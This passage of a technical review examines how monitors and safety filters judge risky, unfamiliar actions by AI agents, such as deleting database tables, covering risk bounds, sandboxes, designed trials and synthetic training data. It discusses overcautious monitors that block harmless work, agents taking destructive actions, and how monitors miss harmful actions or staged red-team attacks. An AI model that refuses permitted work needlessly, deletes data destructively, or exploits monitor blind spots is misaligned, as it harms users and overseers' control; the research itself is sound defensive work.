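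In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher when Γ was 2. The new bounds showed that hidden reasons alone could explain that plan's apparent advantage. In both simulations, the researchers knew which step the hidden reasons affected. An agent's logs may meet this condition if the company stores the agent's full input and a person approves only the deletion, but they will not if people steer the agent throughout the session.

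*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) uses bounds to prove predictors wrong, without assuming any limit on how strongly hidden reasons affect the choice of action. The thesis applies the bounds to *digital twins*, which are simulations meant to predict how a real system responds to actions. For a one-step example, suppose engineers delete 40% of the tables in some group, and 30% of those deletions do harm. If somebody deleted every table, the rate of harm would be between 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% and 12% + 60% = 72%, whatever the engineers' reasons were, so a model that predicts 2% must be wrong. The test is weakest for rare actions. If engineers delete only 1% of the tables, and 30% of those deletions do harm, the range is 0.3% to 99.3%, and almost any prediction is consistent with it.

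### MOPO and MOReL

Reinforcement learning researchers met a similar problem when they trained agents entirely on recorded data, because the agents exploited errors in their world models. Two methods from 2020 made the agents pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a),

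where u(s, a) measures the model's uncertainty about taking action a in situation s. They prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total cannot exceed the total that the agent would really earn. An agent that maximises the penalised total then has a guaranteed minimum.

The penalty in the proof can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, λ is 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. An error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities then subtracts 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by experiment and base u on the spread that an ensemble of models predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and the penalty will be too small if the models share an error.

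*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard boundary instead. It divides situation-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and in its model any unknown pair leads to a final state called HALT with a large negative reward. In practice, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair counts as unknown if the models in an ensemble disagree by more than a set amount. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory. Allowing risky steps is less attractive when a single one can destroy a database.

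Yu and colleagues' experiments also show that a ban on unfamiliar behaviour can rule out better results. They gave MOPO recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running and asked it to make the robot jump as well. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty. But it did poorly on some recordings from a single half-trained agent. On one such walking task, MOPO scored 18, while a method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these recordings were too similar to each other to train a good model, and a company's logs may have the same problem.

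Both methods now appear in textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

### Safety filters that avoid the unknown

MOPO and MOReL train an agent to be cautious, whereas a safety filter checks the actions of any agent, as a monitor does. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe for robots that work from camera images. It counts accidents predicted by its world model as failures, along with transitions that the model cannot predict reliably. It then works out which states still allow the robot to avoid both. If a proposed action would take the robot outside those states, a backup policy takes over.

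UNISafe measures uncertainty by comparing the predictions of an ensemble of models. It subtracts the randomness that each model predicts, so that an action with a known but variable result does not count as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to control the error rate. For each held-out recording, they find the level that uncertainty exceeds in only a small share of steps. With 99 recordings and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these levels.

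This calibration limits how often the filter flags a familiar recording as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar actions the filter will miss. In a simulated driving task, raising the threshold by 0.3 from its calibrated value reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall to the table. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty, and the last row shows UNISafe without the correction for randomness:

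| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and increased the number of successes, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. The version without the correction prevented slightly more failures but left far more attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot on the block-stacking game Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. They note that the world model can also be wrong in familiar situations, where uncertainty is low and so can't be used to detect the error.

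*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises UNISafe for keeping robots out of unseen regions that may be safe. It proposes adjusting the threshold during use, according to how wrong recent predictions were. *When World Models Lie* (2026) similarly updates its estimate of the model's errors as the robot moves, but acknowledges that this method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee. Learning from errors helps a robot whose predictions gradually get worse, but does not help much if the first error is the deletion of a live database. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead reduces pessimism by considering only worst cases that are plausible given the training data.

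### How much a filter has to refuse

Developers can also calibrate a filter on recorded hazards to limit its miss rate, the share of hazards it lets through. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that guaranteeing a miss rate of at most δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards that were not used in training, which is 99 for a 1% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee holds on average, and only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Few companies will have records of 99 disasters of the relevant kind, and a new agent may cause different ones.

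A filter can meet this guarantee and still refuse far too much, because the guarantee does not limit false alarms. Mootz and colleagues calculate how many safe actions a filter must refuse if it is to stop every known hazard. They group the recorded cases that look alike to the filter and assume that it makes one decision per group. The filter must then refuse every case in any group that contains a hazard, including the safe ones.

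The earlier example of 1,000 deletions shows how much this depends on the filter's information. All 30 harmful deletions were among the 50 for which nobody had checked for a backup. If the filter's input includes whether anybody checked, it can stop all 30 by refusing those 50, which blocks only 20 of the 970 safe deletions, or about 2%. Without that information, all 1,000 deletions fall into one group, and stopping the harmful ones means refusing all 970 safe ones too.

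Experiments with robots support this. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three filters with the same limit on misses. The filter with its own image-processing network, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. In a test with a robot that pours rice, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) compared a filter that used only camera images with one that also had another type of sensor data. Pouring from an empty bottle is safe, and the filter with the extra data allowed it 60% of the time, compared with 18% for the camera-only filter.

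### The most dangerous plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose to bound the risk of an action by considering many *theories*, each a complete account of how the environment works. A Bayesian predictor gives each theory a probability based on the data. Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a serious danger. Suppose the predictor gives a 99% probability to the theory that a nightly job copies the invoice table and 1% to the theory that it does not. The average risk of losing the data by deleting the table is then 1%, so a gate with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion.

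The proposed gate instead uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the probability of all theories ranked above it).

For any α up to 0.01, the gate keeps the theory that the nightly job skips the table. Under this theory, the deletion is certain to cause harm, so the gate blocks it.

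Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the gate has at least a 1 − δ chance of never discarding that theory. As long as the gate keeps the true theory, the highest plausible risk is never below the true risk. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and the company wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the gate must count even very unlikely theories as plausible.

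The proof requires a list of theories that includes the true one, exact calculation of their probabilities, and a definition of harm. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that works with real software. A simpler version of the result also requires that no two theories predict the same data, so it doesn't cover the invoice example, where the logs look the same whether or not the job copies the table. The version with α does not need this condition. A monitor that uses it can keep both theories indefinitely and block the deletion until somebody looks at the other server.

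In the toy experiment with exploding options, the gate rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a gate that used the average risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems, because some simple theories may continue to predict harm from a harmless action however much data there is. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

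In their later design, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues return to a predictor that approximates the average over theories, which does not solve this problem. Their safety theorem addresses the danger that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. It does not cover errors that come only from a lack of data.

### What refusal costs

The main objection to all these methods is that most unfamiliar actions are harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 1% of them are unfamiliar, and one in 200 of the unfamiliar ones would do harm. A monitor that refuses everything unfamiliar sends 1,000 actions a day to human reviewers. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours a day, and 995 of the 1,000 actions are harmless.

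If the reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, they would catch fewer than one of the five harmful actions a day.

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much damage an action could do as well as how likely the damage is. If a review takes three minutes of an engineer's time, costing $5, and the action has a 0.5% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, the expected damage is $250. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions would still prevent about $34 of damage per review on average. If the worst result is $500 of work to restore a backup, the expected damage is $2.50, and the review costs more than it could save on average.

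A monitor can therefore let unfamiliar actions through if they are easy to undo. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 unfamiliar actions are irreversible, and these include four of the five harmful ones. Reviewing those 50 takes two and a half hours a day, and 8% of the reviews concern a harmful action. This works only if the monitor can identify which actions are irreversible, and it may be wrong about that too. The number of reviews will also jump whenever the company introduces a new tool, because every use of it is unfamiliar at first.

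Some false alarms may be unavoidable however good the monitor is. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some rules about a language model's output, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an output breaks the rule. For such a rule, a filter that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how common such cases are in practice.

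Refusal can also do harm directly. Mootz and colleagues guarantee that a system stays safe after a refusal, but this guarantee depends on a reliable backup policy taking over. A robot arm can often stop and hold still, but when a monitor refuses to let an agent restart a failing service, as in the earlier example, the service keeps failing.

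## Collecting data on rare actions

Bounds and refusals limit the damage when a monitor lacks evidence, but only new data can supply the missing evidence. A company can try an action under controlled conditions, run it on a copy of its systems, or train the monitor on recorded, simulated or invented accidents.

### Letting chance decide

In the example used for the adjustment formula, only 5% of the engineers' deletions did harm, because the engineers mostly chose tables with backups. The risk of harm was 25% for an agent that cannot see the backups.

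Now suppose the company picks 100 of its 1,000 old tables at random and deletes them. About 50 will have no backup, and half of those deletions will do harm, which gives the correct 25%. Nobody has to record the backups or even know that they matter. A random choice cannot depend on an unrecorded circumstance z, so

P(z | s, a) = P(z | s),

and the two formulas for observed and forced actions give the same answer. Randomisation also creates overlap. Every table has a propensity of 10%, and the company knows this figure exactly because it set it.

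The experiment would cause 25 harmful deletions. The company could stop after the first one, which would come at about the fourth deletion if the risk is 25%. But ruling out a risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 harmless deletions, and even one loss is unacceptable if the table holds the only copy of the customer records. Cooper and colleagues rejected random assignment of pneumonia patients for a similar reason. In practice, a company will randomise deletions only for tables it is willing to lose, and the result may not hold for other tables.

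Randomly releasing some blocked actions has the same drawback. In the retraining example, the monitor blocked 250 deletions, of which 240 would have done harm. Releasing 5% of them would provide 12 or 13 outcomes, nearly all of them harmful.

Sometimes a reversible action can substitute for the irreversible one. The company could rename randomly chosen tables for a month, so that programs can't find them, and restore the old name if something breaks. This would reveal a billing program that needs a table at the end of the month, though the bill would be delayed.

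### Choosing trials that fill the gaps

If each trial is expensive, it makes sense to choose trials that add the most to the existing log. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose a way to do this when the aim is to estimate how well a new policy performs. Let d(s, a) be the share of the new policy's steps that it spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting less. Let q(s, a) be the share of that pair in the logs and trials combined. Their method chooses trials that minimise the mismatch

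Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a), summed over all situations and actions.

The mismatch is 1 if the data match the new policy exactly, and it grows without limit as the amount of data on an action the policy uses approaches zero. It also equals the average squared importance weight, so the effective sample size is the number of records divided by the mismatch.

The earlier log of 1,000 decisions about unused tables contained ten deletions, and the new agent would delete half of the tables. The company can add 100 records in several ways:

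| Source of the 100 extra records | Deletions in the data | Mismatch | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra records | 10 of 1,000 | 25.3 | 40 |
| Engineers, acting as before | 11 of 1,100 | 25.3 | 44 |
| The new agent | 60 of 1,100 | 4.8 | 227 |
| Deletions only | 110 of 1,100 | 2.8 | 396 |

Running the new agent itself is therefore not the most efficient trial, because half of its choices repeat what the log already covers.

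Over several steps, a trial also has to reach the situation of interest. An agent cannot start a session halfway through a database change that it has not made. If x(s, a) is the share of trial steps spent on each pair, then for every situation s

Σ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(start in s) + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over actions, the second over all earlier situations and actions, and γ is the discount factor. The equation says that visits to s must come from sessions that start there or from steps that lead there. Any non-negative x that satisfies it corresponds to a real policy, which takes action a in situation s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′). The search problem is convex, so a computer can find the best x.

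The probabilities P(s | s′, a′) are unknown for actions that are missing from the log. The method therefore starts by assuming that an untried action leads to every situation with equal probability. Each round then involves designing trials, running them and updating the estimates, which are used to design the next round. Li and colleagues used three rounds.

They tested the method in three environments. In a gridworld with 15 squares, the old policy mostly stayed on the left while the new one walked around a wall to a goal. In LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing, the new policy sometimes fired a side engine close to the ground. The third test used recorded traffic scenes from the company Waymo, but the trials ran in a simulator and not on the road. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) of the estimated total reward, which was really about 3 in the gridworld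 and 14 in LunarLander:

| Test | Logged sessions | Trials | Logs only | Random trials | New policy's own trials | Designed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 10 | 2.97 | 2.85 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
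| Waymo | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In the gridworld, increasing the log from 100 to 500 sessions reduced the error only from 2.97 to 2.38, while five designed trials reduced it to 0.29. The design mattered most when there were few trials. With 200 trials on the Waymo data, running the new policy itself worked about as well as using the designed trials, and with 500 logged scenes and 100 trials it worked slightly better.

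The method concentrates trials on whatever the new policy does often, so a monitor needs a different estimate. Suppose deletions make up 0.1% of the agent's steps and 0.01% of the data. They add only 0.001² / 0.0001 = 0.01 to a mismatch of at least 1, so the method would spend few trials on them. To get more, the company would have to evaluate a policy designed to delete often. Li and colleagues leave the design of trials for unusually bad outcomes to future work. Their criterion also has no term for the harm a trial may do, so dangerous trials still need a simulator or a copy of the system.

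### Running the command on a copy

In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent proposes the same clean-up command in two projects. A file in each project defines what the command does. In one project it removes temporary files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. A monitor given only the command cannot distinguish the two projects, just as the protected and unprotected invoice tables could not be distinguished from the logs.

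The Caper system runs every command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves the state of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files), runs the command and records what happens. A short report lists changed files, attempted network connections and any access to passwords. A language model reads the report and either keeps the result or restores the saved state and sends the agent an explanation.

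Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. They also gave the same language model less information:

| Information for the monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
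| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The predictions came from the same model, which read the command and the files it referred to. They prevented at least as much harm as real observations did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But when the monitor used predictions, its uncertainty remained so high that it blocked most of the harmless twins. Real observations removed nearly all of these false alarms.

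The twins were designed to require this kind of evidence, which may explain why the sandbox helped more here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The benefit also depended on the model that read the report. With a weaker model, observed effects reduced false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Running the commands added about half a second per allowed command, and the cost of model use rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

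A sandbox cannot safely reproduce everything. Caper disconnects the container from the internet because restoring the saved state would not undo a message already sent. *ShellVis*, a 2026 tool for testing scripts, faces the same problem with requests that delete an account on another server or cost money. *ShellVis* suggests that a person could supply the expected reply by hand so that the script can continue, but it does not test this, and the reply would still be a prediction.

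Sandboxes can also miss delayed harm. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a copy of a group of online services that tracks a repair's effects for 60 simulated seconds by default. That may be long enough to see a service slow down, but not to see harm that appears weeks later. Software can behave differently on another day, and a hostile program may detect the sandbox and delay its attack. A sandbox also doesn't show how customers or colleagues would react.

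A sandbox's isolation can fail. In a test with 66 commands, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found one that deleted a decoy file outside the permitted folder without warning. A company should therefore keep valuable data out of the sandbox's reach. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends stating the assumptions behind each test, since the result applies to real use only as far as they hold. For the invoice table, the main assumption would be that the copy includes every program that reads the table.

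### Learning from simulated and real crashes

A simulator can also produce training data. It can rerun the same situation with a different action, whereas a log records only what followed the action somebody took. *BranchDrive* (2026) uses a driving simulator this way to record several outcomes for each situation. A model that ignores the action has a higher training error on such data.

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) added simulated driving to a world model's training data because recordings of human drivers contain few dangerous manoeuvres. They used about 4 million clips of ordinary driving from online videos, 85,000 clips with precisely recorded actions and 88,000 clips from the simulator CARLA. About half of the simulated clips were hazardous. In these, a competent program drove for one second before the car turned sharply, forced its way into another lane or accelerated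 towards the vehicle ahead.

The researchers had no real recordings of dangerous actions to compare with the model's videos, so they asked people which videos looked most realistic and which best followed the specified path. ReSim received the most votes on both questions, and the version without simulated data did worse. This is evidence that simulated mistakes improve predictions for unfamiliar actions, but a convincing video may still show the wrong outcome.

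Other tests measure the benefit more clearly. On ordinary driving from a dataset the model had not seen, simulated data reduced the average deviation from the specified path from 1.18 to 0.86. The researchers also used the model to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where exactly one of them failed. Each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. Choosing with the model raised the score to 69.7 without simulated data and 74.1 with it. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2, so the model still chose the wrong policy in many scenes.

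Recordings of real accidents are another source of data, and collecting them doesn't require causing any accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a model trained on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, 6,194 of which showed a crash. When given 100 new scenes, each from half a second before a real collision, the model predicted a collision in 86 of them, compared with 9 and 12 for two earlier models trained mostly on safe driving. The earlier models often predicted that the car would brake or the other vehicle would disappear.

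The new model predicted crashes in only 8% of routine clips from the same video collection and at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset, so it was not simply predicting crashes everywhere. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, it correctly chose braking at all 30 decision points after the dummy had started to cross, while one of the earlier models did so at only 30% of them. Its training also gave extra weight to other road users, so the accident videos may not explain the whole improvement.

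Accident records overrepresent actions that caused harm. People save and share videos of crashes more often than videos of near misses, and companies may similarly write reports only about deletions that went wrong. A monitor can learn from such records how harm happens, but not how often these actions cause it.

### Examples that somebody staged

Guard models such as AgentDoG learn from sessions that language models invented. *StepShield* (2026), which tests how early monitors detect misbehaving agents, also uses invented sessions because real incidents are too rare for statistical analysis, companies keep their logs private, and deliberately running malicious agents raises ethical problems.

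Invented data usually contain far more harm than real work does, which distorts predicted probabilities. If the staged cases otherwise resemble real ones, a simple formula corrects this:

real odds of harm = predicted odds × (overall odds in real work / overall odds in training).

Suppose half of the training examples are harmful, but only one in 1,000 real deletions is. A predicted risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Adjusted for the lower rate of harm in real deletions, the odds become 9 to 999, a risk of about 0.9%. To make this correction, a company needs to know the overall rate of harm in real work, and a company with few records may not know it.

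It also assumes that staged harm looks like real harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this holds for a monitor that detects users attempting cyberattacks. The monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it runs. Much of its training data came from automated *red-teaming*, in which another model plays the user and tries to get the agent to do something harmful.

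The researchers trained one version on red-team sessions alone and another on a mixture that included sessions from real use and from outside suppliers. Both training sets were of similar size. The scores are a form of AUROC that counts only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms:

| Training data | Score on new red-team sessions | Score on sessions from real use and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team sessions only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
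| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A monitor that scored very well on staged attacks did much worse on the other sessions. The other sessions were partly harder, since even the mixed version scored lower on them. But changing the training data recovered more than half of the difference, so the red-team sessions must have lacked something important. Invented tool responses were apparently not the main problem. When tested on sessions with real tools, a probe trained on responses made up by a language model scored only 0.012 lower than one trained on real tools, a difference that could be due to chance.

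A wider variety of examples may help more than a larger number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to make three different judgments and tested them on several kinds of conversation. For a typical kind, about 7 to 11 invented examples of that same kind were enough for half of the possible improvement. How well examples of one kind worked for the others depended on the judgment:

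| Judgment | AUROC on other kinds, invented examples | AUROC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is the situation high-stakes? | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Could the reply injure someone? | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Does the reply follow the instruction? | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance. This is a concern for monitors of agents because they make a similar judgment when deciding whether an action goes beyond the user's request. Errors in that judgment caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode.

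Poor transfer can be hard to notice. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that detect hidden instructions from attackers, reports that one detector's recall fell sharply on text about code while its false alarms stayed low. A company using that detector would get few complaints and might conclude that it was working.

More encouragingly, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that tuning monitors on invented examples also improved their performance in more realistic tests.

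Staged tests can also make a monitor look better or worse than it is. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's results, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, compared with 17% in the test on real actions described earlier. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so staging does not explain the whole gap. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately vague requests, in which 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) got through. Some of the harmful actions never reached the monitor, but it still missed about 70% of those that did.

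### Which method fits which gap?

The right method depends on whether the log has no records of an action, too few, or records from special circumstances:

| Method | No records | Too few records | Confounded records | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials on live systems | Solves | Solves slowly | Solves | Real harm |
| Designed trials | Solves | Solves with fewer trials | Solves only if the old logs are left out or corrected | Real harm, unless the trials run on a copy |
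| Sandbox | Solves for immediate effects | Same | Same | Misses outside systems and delayed harm |
| Simulator | Solves if the simulator is accurate | Same | Same | Building the simulator and checking its accuracy |
| Accident records | Helps | Helps | Does not solve | Over-represents harm |
| Invented examples | Helps | Helps | Does not solve | May teach the monitor what staged harm looks like |

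Li and colleagues' method pools old and new records, so a large set of confounded logs can outweigh the results of designed trials. If 1,000 logged deletions suggest a risk of 3% and 50 trials show the true risk is 60%, the pooled estimate is about 6%. The company should estimate the risk from the trials alone, or correct the logs for confounding before pooling them.

A direct check is often the easiest way to get evidence about the coding agent's deletion. The company can look for a backup in seconds and run the command in a sandbox to see what it removes. If the company still doesn't know whether another program needs the table, it can rename the table for a month and see whether anything breaks. Invented examples are more useful for training the monitor to request these checks than for estimating the risk to a particular table.
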